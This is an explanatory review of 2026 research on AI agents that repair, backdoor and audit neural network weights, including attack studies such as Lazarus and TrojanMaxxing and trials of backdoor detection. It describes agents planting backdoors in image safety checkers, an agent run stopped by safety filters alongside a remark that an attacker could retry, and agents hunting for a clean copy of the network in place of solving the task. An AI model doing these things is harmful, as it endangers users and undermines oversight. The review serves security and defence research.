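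Two unrelated edits fixed the same symptom, so a higher score is poor evidence that an agent found the cause. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly points out that an agent may have found a successful edit by search rather than understanding. A better test would use faults whose locations the researchers know.

### Bench the Weights

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 42 public pretrained networks. Most classify text or images, and the rest perform tasks such as speech recognition, depth estimation or image generation. The networks have between 1 million and 230 million weights, with a median of 23 million.

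An AI agent planted two or three faults in each network, changing at most 3% of its weights. The faults deleted nothing, so an exact repair was always possible. The changed weights had to look normal. Shortcuts such as refitting a layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing only one fault had to recover less than 20%. The planting agent also had to restore the network almost fully itself, with the same tools and budget as the repairing agents. In a toy example, one fault makes six units of a digit classifier respond to mirror images of their usual strokes, and a second mixes up the order in which the next layer reads those units. A repairer has to fix both before the classifier works again.

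The repairing agent, or solver, gets 25 minutes, 50 forward passes and a Python environment. It can read any of the weights and change up to 3% of them, but it can't compute gradients or see the original network. Nobody tells the solver that the network has been tampered with, but it does learn the original's score, presented as the score of another network with the same architecture, which is a strong hint that something is wrong.

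The score is the share of lost performance that the repair wins back on hidden test data:

recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified)

If the faults cut a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and the agent raises it to 49%, recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 63%. A problem counts as solved at 75% recovery.

Faro and colleagues tested 19 models, each twice on every network. These eight show the spread:

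| Model | Release in 2026 | Mean recovery | Problems solved | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 80% | 73% | $4.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 49% | 35% | $1.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 38% | 29% | $8.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 33% | 21% | $6.18 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 28% | 29% | $4.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 16% | 5% | $2.73 |
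| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 11% | 0% | $0.70 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 4% | 0% | $0.45 |

No model released before September solved more than one of the 42 problems. GPT-6 Astra then solved 29% of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 73% ten weeks later. Google's and Anthropic's best results also came from models released in November. Faro and colleagues suspect that the leading companies may already train their models on similar tasks. Eleven problems remain unsolved.

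### Why agents undo correct repairs

Faro and colleagues report that most agents find the faults but fail to fix them. They use a generous measure, counting a fault as found if the agent edits one of the modified blocks of weights or names the right layer. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a layer, it was a modified one 85% of the time, but picking a similar layer at random would have been right 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named layers about as accurately (84%, against 63% by chance) but solved only 4% of the problems.

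The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it. Because the faults mask each other, fixing the first one hardly changes the score, and the agent concludes that its idea was wrong. In 85% of the cases where agents undid a correct edit, the edit had not improved the score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol kept about half of their correct edits that did not improve the score, while most other models kept a quarter to a third.

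On one text classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both repaired the first of two faults. Fable discarded the repair when the score didn't change. Astra kept it because the repaired layers now looked like the undamaged ones, then repaired the second fault and restored the network. The models with the best results also more often proposed testing the network on the same examples before and after an edit, which makes a small improvement easier to see.

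On nine of the problems, giving the models two hours instead of 25 minutes raised Gemini 4 Neon's recovery from 25% to 83%, GPT-6.2 Sol's from 50% to 65%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 27% to 58%. The longer runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes, but Neon used a median of only 93. Telling the models to reason harder had no consistent effect. The main results therefore partly measure speed, and an auditor with a whole day could probably expect better ones.

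Six of the 19 models also searched their machine for a clean copy of the network, which would have made the diagnosis unnecessary, but the machine didn't have one. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched for one in 46% of its attempts. The agents seemed to start searching when their diagnosis had stalled.

### The same kind of agent makes the fault and repairs it

The agents that planted the faults ran mostly on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Planting took a median of 2.6 hours and $13 per network, or about $25 per network kept, including failed attempts. A repair attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.75, or about $6.50 per solved problem.

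These results don't show that repair takes fewer resources than sabotage, because the planting agent had to block the obvious shortcuts and carry out a full repair itself, and a saboteur could skip both steps. The two roles also differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 helped build the benchmark but solved only 5% of it. As a builder, it started from the intact network and had far more time.

These faults are also easier to notice than the ones that worry auditors most, because they lower the network's score. A backdoor usually leaves ordinary performance intact, so the agent has no drop in score to guide its repair. Faro and colleagues acknowledge that agents that edit weights well could also change a network in ways that are hard to detect.

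### WeightBench and side effects

A repair can also damage something else. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, include this in the score for their own 42 tasks, which cover networks from 2,000 to 7 billion weights:

S = G · e^(−2.23 D) · (1 − 0.1 u) · (1 − 0.1 c)

G is the improvement on the target task as a share of the possible improvement, D is the loss on other tasks, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. If D is 0.1, even a perfect repair scores no more than 0.8. The factors for u and c can each lower the score by at most 10%.

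On tasks that involve only reading weights, with no forward passes, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. On repairs, Sol scored 0.57 and Opus 0.40, although Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, all of which involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus scored above zero on three of those four and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models that tried them scored zero. When the target was a language model, no agent's repair came close to one made with gradients. The scores are lower bounds because runs that the monitoring software flagged as possible cheating count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody has reviewed any yet.

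In one group of tasks, the agent has to judge whether a model lacks a skill or has the skill but something is blocking it. An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging needs to answer much the same question. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

How a network was trained also affects how well agents can edit it. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, had agents correct image classifiers and scored the agents on side effects as well as success. On one hard task, GPT-6 Astra's net score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 when the classifier's training had included practice edits. A developer could use such training to make later repairs easier. It might also make tampering easier, but the study didn't test this.

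### Models trained to read weights

A model can be trained specifically to read networks, whereas general-purpose agents have to work out how to do it themselves. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fed the weights of tiny transformers into a three-billion-parameter language model as vectors instead of printed numbers, and trained it to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons.

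The first experiment tried to teach the model to predict a network's output from its weights. When the model had to calculate a whole block of the network at once, accuracy stalled at 45%, a score it reached through a shortcut that ignored the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% only when the model calculated each step separately and ordinary code joined the steps.

The team then trained an oracle on networks with ten kinds of harmless abnormality and tested it on backdoors, which it had never seen. On the standard type, the oracle gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four types, including faint backdoors and some made to evade detection, the figure was 81%. The best simple statistical detector did slightly better than the oracle on the standard type in this mixed test, but no better than chance on two of the others. The oracle scored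 at least 74% on every type.

At the setting where it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks, a high false positive rate. Among 100 networks of which one had a backdoor, it would flag about 21, and about 20 of those would be clean. Kabra and colleagues say that the oracle detects statistical traces that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism itself.

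### How far these networks are from frontier models

The oracle's targets have about 2,000 weights each. The MIT game networks have 17,253 each, the largest network in Bench the Weights has 230 million, and the largest in WeightBench has 7 billion. The sizes of the leading closed models aren't public, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, over 4,000 times as many as the largest network in Bench the Weights and nearly 60 million times as many as a game network.

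Even a small language model has too many weights to read as text. In the most compact format Kundu tested, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, Qwen3.5-0.8B would take about two billion tokens, and a model the size of Kimi K2 would take 2.6 trillion. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in every weight directly will take too much compute beyond a few million parameters.

On a large model, an agent therefore has to use code to decide which weights to examine, as the agents in Bench the Weights did. Their results are a better guide than the game-naming tests to what might work on frontier models, although nobody has yet run such a test on a network anywhere near that size.

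## Attack studies: what internal access gives an attacker

In Bench the Weights, agents planted faults so that other agents could repair them. In November 2026, several groups tested whether weights can be altered to benefit an attacker. They all assumed that the attacker could already change the stored weights.

### A backdoor in an agent's model

Microsoft's attack, Lazarus, targets models that run AI agents. The attacker tampers with the model so that it outputs a command of the attacker's choice when a secret trigger appears. The agent's software may then run that command. Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus on three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion weights, using a harmless command that prints a marker.

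On the smallest model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the attack altered seven neurons and needed only 23 example sessions. The model then output the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to tamper with. It output the command 51% of the time after an edit based on 23 examples and 84% of the time after one based on about 2,400.

These figures come from scoring the models on recorded sessions. When Nemotron generated text freely, it also produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). In one setup, though, it produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. At that rate, the command would have about a 75% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 ordinary sessions, which might expose the backdoor. Tampering also seems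 to have made Qwen slightly less capable. Its pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%, a drop that a user who had never tested the original would be unlikely to notice.

The attack needs little computing power. Microsoft says that an attacker can tamper with a model using a machine with enough memory to run it (reported in 송, 2026, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*).

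Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, which found it autonomously in February 2026. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had set the goal by asking it to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. People had also found related attacks without an AI's help. *Stealth edits for provably fixing or attacking large language models* (2024) describes small weight changes that alter a model's response to one chosen prompt. These changes require no access to the training data and often take so little computation that malware could make them.

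### Agents that make the edit themselves

Lazarus makes its edits with a fixed procedure, whereas *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) left the editing to AI agents. The study targeted five open-weight vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Each has fewer than five billion weights. Three of the models check images for unsafe content, and the attacker wants them to pass a harmful image as safe. The other two answer questions about text in images, and the attacker wants them to give a specific false answer that the attacker has chosen.

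The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They could read and edit the target model's weights and run the model on sample images, and they succeeded in seven of the eight reported runs. With the trigger present, the tampered image checkers passed 93–100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The other two models gave the attacker's answer 78–100% of the time, depending on the test set. Scores on ordinary images hardly changed. Each successful run cost $10 to $29 in model fees, and the successful runs on the image checkers took one to two and a half hours.

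Anthropic's safety filters stopped the eighth run after half an hour. An attacker could have tried again or used the other agent, which succeeded on the same target.

Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor without training is now possible just by asking an agent to do it. But their agents had detailed instructions, purpose-built tools and a server that scored each attempt. The study doesn't show how far someone would get without them.

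In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave their agents much less to work with. Each of five language models received a target's weights and a description of the backdoor, but could not run the target, compute gradients or use any examples of the task. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a photo classifier, and a language model with half a billion weights that sorts news articles. An attack succeeded when the target gave the attacker's chosen label to an input containing the trigger.

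| Method | Success on digits | Success on photos | Success on news | Accuracy on ordinary photos (92.0% before tampering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 91.6% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.8% | 94.6% | 100% | 90.7% |

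Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. On the language model, the other four did little or no better than the untouched model's error rate of 0.9%. Some successful edits also did obvious damage. DeepSeek's version of the photo classifier lost more than 22 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photos, so its user would probably notice.

Each percentage describes one edited model, not how often attempts succeed. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so they can't say how often each language model failed or refused. Still, the gap between Astra and the others resembles the one in Bench the Weights, where Astra was also the first to do well. The abilities to repair a network and to tamper with it may therefore improve together.

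### A learned search that did not beat chance

More automation doesn't always help. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for attacking and inspecting models, and applies it to 18 models with between 124 million and 31 billion weights. One tool uses reinforcement learning to decide which weights to change. It looked only for small changes with large effects on a model's predictions, without targeting a particular behaviour. Tanveer compared it with random changes on four models and found no statistically significant advantage, but with only five runs per method on each model, the test could have missed a modest one.

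Tanveer also tried to plant a specific short output in three of the models. Neither the learned search nor random changes succeeded in 500 steps, while ordinary gradient optimisation succeeded on all three. In the main runs across all 18 models, gradient optimisation planted the output in eight, and in three more with different settings. The fastest run on a model with over a billion weights took five and a half minutes. Longer outputs that took the form of a tool-use request were harder to plant, and succeeded on three of the ten models tried.

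An attack counts as a success here if the planted output appeared in full in one generated answer, so success is weak evidence that the model was still usable. In one tampered model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to nearly 10,900 on reference prompts. Tanveer compared six tampered models closely with their originals, and only one stayed within the study's limit for changed predictions.

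### What search adds to ordinary training

As with circuit discovery, an attacker who can edit the weights can usually also fine-tune the model, or poison it by training it on examples that teach a hidden behaviour. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both lead an agent to run malicious code. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that automated search gives an attacker any advantage. Showing that would require comparing attackers with the same access, target and budget, only some of whom have the search tool.

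Of these studies, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to such a comparison. On the language model, Astra's edit and poisoned fine-tuning both succeeded every time, and accuracy on ordinary articles was almost the same (94.5% against 94.0%). Astra did somewhat better on photos. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how much computing the edits took, so their study can't show which method takes less. The poisoned training runs on the language model needed less than 14 GiB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

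Dabholkar and colleagues describe their attack as much cheaper than methods based on training, but their main results include no matching training run. The available prices suggest any saving is small in absolute terms. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, used gradients to hide a harmless marker phrase inside the MIT team's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B. No AI agent wrote the edit. The phrase appeared in 268 of 283 answers when the trigger was present and in none of 283 when it was absent. The model scored 50.5% in maths with the altered repair, against 51.5% with the unaltered one. Repeating the work, including the tests, cost about $9 in computing time. That excludes the experiments that led to the method, so a first attempt would have cost more.

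Agents may do more to reduce the skill an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues' editors worked from a description in ordinary language, whereas Mendoza-Smith had to design a training procedure with several competing goals. But specialists ran all of these experiments. To measure the effect on skill, someone would have to give beginners the same task with and without one of these agents, and nobody did. A fair test would also let the comparison group use a coding agent for ordinary fine-tuning, since that might lower the skill needed just as much.

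An editor that needs no examples could also help an attacker who lacks data. In the Wang study this advantage was small, because the poisoned models were trained on standard public datasets. It would matter more for a model whose task involves private records. Lazarus, by contrast, needed examples and did much better on Qwen with thousands of them than with 23.

A small edit can still be easy to detect. Astra's edit changed 0.02% of the news classifier's weights, while poisoned fine-tuning changed nearly all of them. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes nearly all of a model's weights, so a poisoned model can look like any other customised copy. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's advice to look for large changes concentrated in a few places, which is the pattern Lazarus leaves. The agents that make such edits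 can often find them as well.

The clearest contribution of automated search so far is probably the idea behind Lazarus. An agent that can invent attacks may find some that existing defences don't cover. A single discovery can't show how often this will happen, or whether a human specialist would have found the same idea as quickly.

### Three attackers

A *supplier of weights* gains the most from tampering, because other people will run the altered model. Suppliers include publishers of modified copies, developers' own employees, and intruders who have broken into an account or system that stores the weights. A company that builds its own models is therefore also exposed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that high training costs encourage people to share and reuse models, so one compromised model can affect many users.

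The supplier still has to get people to use the model, and the trigger has to reach it. The harm then depends on what the model is allowed to do. An agent with access to passwords and the internet could give an attacker control of a user's account. A supplier who trains models already has the data and equipment for poisoning, so an editing agent may add little. It might help an insider or intruder more, if they can reach the weights only briefly and can't run a training job.

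A *user of an open model* is more likely to want help that the model would normally refuse than to hide a backdoor, which would be pointless in a model that nobody else will run. This attacker can already remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues leave open whether agents could weaken safety training by editing weights directly, so there is no measured uplift from automated search for this attacker.

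An *outsider with only an interface* can't carry out any of the tampering described here. Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume anyone could gain write access through a public interface. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so an outsider can benefit from internal access to a different model, though the tampering studies provide no evidence of how much. An outsider might also exploit a backdoor someone else planted. In Dabholkar and colleagues' scenario, an attacker who knows the trigger only has to submit an image to the service running the tampered model.

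One person can have more than one of these roles. A user who downloads an open model, alters it and uploads the result becomes a supplier. The attack on image checkers assumes an attacker who does this.

### From the laboratory to real attacks

The success rates in these studies mostly measure what a model outputs. For a real attack to work, the agent's software would also have to accept the command, the agent would need permission to run it, and nothing else could block it. The Hacker News notes that the Lazarus success rates don't measure how often a full attack works, and Tanveer stresses that a correctly formatted request to use a tool is not an executed action. In one Microsoft demonstration, however, a tampered model did get a script to run inside a test container.

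The studies also can't show whether a backdoor would survive the changes users make to a model after downloading it, such as compressing it to save memory. When Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their tampered models, one backdoor kept working at both levels of compression they tried. Others stopped working, usually because the model itself no longer worked properly. In Tanveer's tests, the stronger of two forms of rounding removed the planted output from every model that had produced it before. An attacker who planned for compression might do better, but neither study tested that.

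The researchers also chose their own targets, triggers and measures of success. Hughes, Xing and colleagues say in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that research on data poisoning and defences against it is out of step with the real threats they care about. The same may be true of weight editing. In these experiments, the researchers never had to persuade strangers to download a model or get one past a security team looking for tampering.

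Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but this covers only one technique and one company's observations. None of the studies or reports discussed here documents a real attack in which someone secretly edited a language model's weights to give it a backdoor. Reports of "malicious models" may refer to model files that carry ordinary malware, which Microsoft treats as a separate problem from behaviour hidden in the weights. Malware scanners are designed to detect the malware, not the hidden behaviour.

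The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A working backdoor could easily go unnoticed because, as Tanveer notes, users don't necessarily check a model's weights for hidden behaviour before using it. Attackers may also have had little reason to use one, if stolen passwords or ordinary malware give them the same access with less effort.

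## Detection trials: can agents find tampered weights?

A fair test of whether agents can find tampered weights must include many clean models as well as backdoored ones, because a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used more than 900 clean models, the most of any trial.

### Turning a weight change into words

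In Bulut's scenario, a company has a small language model that writes code, and a supplier sends back a fine-tuned version of it, called an *update*. The company also has a *brief*, a few sentences on what the update is supposed to change. When the prompt contains a secret phrase, the main backdoor makes the model write code that sends web requests to the wrong address, with the ending "test" replaced by "invalid". Nobody can register an address with either ending, so the experiment could do no harm.

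A fixed script compares the original weights with the update's and writes a one-page summary. The more useful of its two tables covers 115 tokens that appear in the correct answers to six ordinary coding tasks. For each token *a*, the script feeds the token's vector x(a) into the last MLP layer of both models and takes the difference between the outputs:

d(a) = MLP_update(x(a)) − MLP_original(x(a))

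After a rescaling step, it scores every token *t* in the vocabulary against this difference:

s(a, t) = e(t) · d(a)

Here e(t) is the vector that the model's output step uses for *t*. A high score means that when the model is about to write *a*, or has just read it, the update pushes the model towards writing *t*. Each row gives one token *a* and the five tokens *t* with the highest scores. In one backdoored update, the row for "test" listed "invalid" and four variants of the same word.

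Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many of these scores, so Bulut trained 22 clean updates as a baseline. Each row shows how many of them raise the same token in the same place. None raised "invalid" at "test". The other table covers every layer but captures only the main directions of each change. Neither table can reveal the trigger, because the script processes tokens one at a time, without the text around them.

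GPT-6 Astra then reads the brief, the six tasks and the page, without any tools. It reports up to three suspicious changes and estimates the probability that the update does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag. The brief matters because a company may want its code to use a new address, and no one can tell from the weights alone whether the company asked for that.

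### What the reviewer caught and missed

Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M. Astra flagged 40 of the 47 (85%) updates that had the main backdoor in fully retrained layers, and it described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, a false positive rate of 2.2%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 4.1%.

Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47 updates, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. When the brief allowed the redirect, Astra flagged only one. Six of the seven pages it missed listed the word "invalid", usually in just one or two rows, so Astra, like agents in the auditing games, sometimes had the right clue and didn't act on it.

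Bulut had designed the page with this backdoor in mind, and the method did worse on other backdoors. Astra flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to a new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut also asked another language model to propose backdoors, so that some would come from an independent source, and Astra caught 2 of 16.

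It also found none of 48 backdoored *adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an otherwise unchanged model. These adapters altered only the attention parts of the network, so the table based on the last MLP layer was empty. Other researchers have used labelled examples to train detectors that read adapters' weights, so the failure may come from this particular page.

The language model may not have added much. Bulut also wrote a simple rule that flags a page if a token from a web address strongly raises a word that the example answers don't contain. The rule caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, the same number as Astra, but flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. On a wider set of cases, including ones where the brief allowed the redirect, Astra's average accuracy was 92.8% and the rule's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The script therefore does most of the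 detection, before the language model reads anything.

Unlike the rule, Astra needed no adjustment for a new model. On a version of Gemma with a billion weights, Astra flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones, while the rule, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But an even cruder rule, which uses only how unusual the page's top score is, made no mistakes on that model.

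### Picking the bad model from a pair

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute gave Astra an easier task. Astra received the weights of two language models, 190 million each, as plain text and had to say which model was poisoned without running any code. The poisoned model wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the team had mixed the poison in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the team had added it in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

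The ten runs in each test used the same pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than ten different pairs would be. If Astra consistently preferred one of the two models, for any reason, it would score either 10 or 0. In the first test, the clue probably came from the poisoning. A few special tokens that almost never occur in normal text had trained values in the poisoned model and looked untouched in the clean one. Astra took them for the trigger, but they were more likely part of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. In the second test, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

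The team also tested adapters in pairs. One adapter in each pair was harmless, such as one that made the model talk as if to a child, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts. Random guessing would score that high only about 1% of the time, although all the attempts used the same four adapters. When the bad behaviour needed a trigger, Astra performed at about chance, getting 13 of 32 right at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at another.

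Astra did not find a trigger in any of these tests. The weights may still contain information about the trigger, since Bulut describes a recent statistical method that finds one token of a trigger phrase from the weights.

Judging a single model is much harder than choosing between two. In an earlier trial by Bulut, a leading language model with its own analysis code picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. It often detected the changed output but didn't report a backdoor unless it found the trigger.

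One reason is that the auditor knows exactly one model in a pair is bad, and so never has to decide how much evidence is enough. Each model also serves as a baseline for the other. If both went through similar fine-tuning, the auditor can ignore the changes they share, because those can't be the backdoor.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a detector's scores for clean models follow a bell curve, and that its scores for backdoored models follow the same curve shifted up by δ standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of picking the bad model from a random pair is

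Φ(δ/√2)

and the chance of catching it alone, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean models, is

Φ(δ − 2.33)

With δ = 2, the detector picks the right model from 92% of pairs but catches only 37% of backdoored models on their own.

A company reviewing an update rarely has an untampered version of the same update to compare it with. The 22 clean updates that Bulut's page draws on are a partial substitute, because they show how normal fine-tuning changes each score. They may explain much of the improvement from 2 of 17 to 40 of 47, although Bulut also changed other things between the two trials.

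### Judging one model at a time

Dabholkar and colleagues tried the harder version on the image-reading models that their own agents had tampered with. An auditing agent could read one model's weights but could not run the model or see the original. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The study gives no totals for the audit, but its attacks produced seven backdoored models from five public ones. If the audit covered only those, five clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare.

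The agent's written notes are better evidence that it found the tampering itself. In the backdoored models, it pointed to unusually large changes in a few layers and to output weights that lined up with the attacker's chosen answer, such as "Safe". When it found large weights in clean models, it checked whether they were normal for the design.

Zeng and colleagues used many more models to test whether agents could find Lazarus, their attack on models that run AI agents. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours for each. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The test set contained 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 unedited public ones.

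| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Astra caught more of the edited models than Opus did, but it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Opus cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 that had backdoors. A user therefore can't rely on either agent to confirm that a downloaded model is safe.

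Zeng and colleagues then turned the agents' approach into an automatic detector. They derived two measurements from how a language model had recognised edited models, and added three based on how the attack constructs its edits. With all five, the detector caught 91.4% of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of 31 clean ones. With only the first two, it caught just as many edited models but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean ones, so much of its precision came from the researchers' knowledge of the attack.

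The 9.7% is 3 models out of 31, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited models used to build the detector and those used to test it were also variants of the same three originals. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

In a small preliminary audit, one Claude Opus 5 session found all seven altered neurons in an edited model and recovered the planted command, but its instructions happened to include one of the altered neurons as an example. A second session, given the same instructions and the original, unedited model, mistook a normal feature of the network for tampering.

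Other studies also found it hard to declare a model clean. Tanveer tested a scanner on 22 models. It marked 4 of the 5 backdoored models as backdoored, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked tiny networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules. Without tools, Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but found only one of three hidden triggers.

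Opus cleared two of the five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. It cleared a third network tentatively, after its time ran out, and never reached a verdict on the fourth. On the fifth, it raised a false alarm and proposed a repair that would have turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. The set-up may explain some of these results, because Anthropic's safety filters interrupted most of these audits.

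### How many flags would be correct

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that a share *p* of models has a backdoor, and that a detector catches a share *d* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models. The share of flags that are correct is then

d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

Bulut's reviewer flags 85% of backdoored models (*d* = 0.85) and 2.2% of clean ones (*f* = 0.022). If a public hub had 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 had a backdoor, the reviewer would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,200 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. If 1 model in 10 had a backdoor, about 81% of its flags would be correct.

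| Detector | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 is backdoored | Correct flags if 1 in 10 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut's reviewer | 85% | 2.2% | 4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Lazarus | 73% | 1.0% | 7% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Lazarus | 56% | 1.9% | 3% | 76% |
| Automatic detector for Lazarus | 91% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle | 94% | 20% | 0.5% | 34% |

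The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different backdoors. It does show how much the false positive rate matters when backdoors are rare. The weight oracle catches the most backdoors, but its false positives would make it the least useful to a hub.

Nobody knows what share of models on public hubs have backdoors. No one has documented a real attack of this kind, so the share may be far below 1 in 1,000, in which case even fewer flags would be correct. A hub could reasonably use such a detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but removing models or accusing their makers because of a flag alone would be unfair.

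The closer examination needs different evidence, because repeating the same review hardly helps. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, every verdict stayed the same. A second test with the same error rates, but whose errors were independent of the first test's, would raise the share of flags that are correct in the 1-in-1,000 case from 4% to about 60%.

A company reviewing one supplier is in a better position if it already has reason to be suspicious, such as a break-in at the supplier. If it initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a flag raises that to 81% and a pass lowers it to about 1.7%. Either result could change what the company does. For example, it can ask the supplier for the training data before accepting a flagged update.

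The company also has the original model, a set of clean updates trained from it, and a trustworthy brief. Bulut's method needs all three, and a hub often lacks them. A hub would need clean updates for every original model it hosts, and uploaders might not state which model they started from or what they meant to change. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs compare each model with its declared original and tell users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

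The 2.2% rate may not carry over to a hub. Bulut's clean updates all used the same kind of task and training settings as the 22 reference models, whereas public models vary much more. Even in Bulut's setting, if the true rate were at the upper limit of 4.1%, the share of flags that are correct would fall to about 2% in the first case and 70% in the second.

### Reading the weights or running the model

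Bulut also tried a test that runs the model and takes little compute, and it worked at least as well as reading the weights. The test runs the original model and the updated one on the six example tasks with their correct answers, for twelve runs in all. A script then lists the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the updated model as under the original. None of the tasks contains the trigger.

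When given this list instead of the page about the weights, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, up from 40, and wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean ones. The improvement on the backdoored updates could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The improvement on adapters, from 0 to 41 of 48, was clearly not due to chance.

The test works without the trigger because training the model to write "invalid" after a secret phrase also makes that word slightly more likely when the phrase is absent. The word is still too unlikely for the model to write, so ordinary testing would miss it, but the increase shows up in the probabilities. A backdoor with a smaller effect when the phrase is absent would be harder to catch this way. The Lazarus edits barely change a model's ordinary predictions, and neither study tried the comparison on them.

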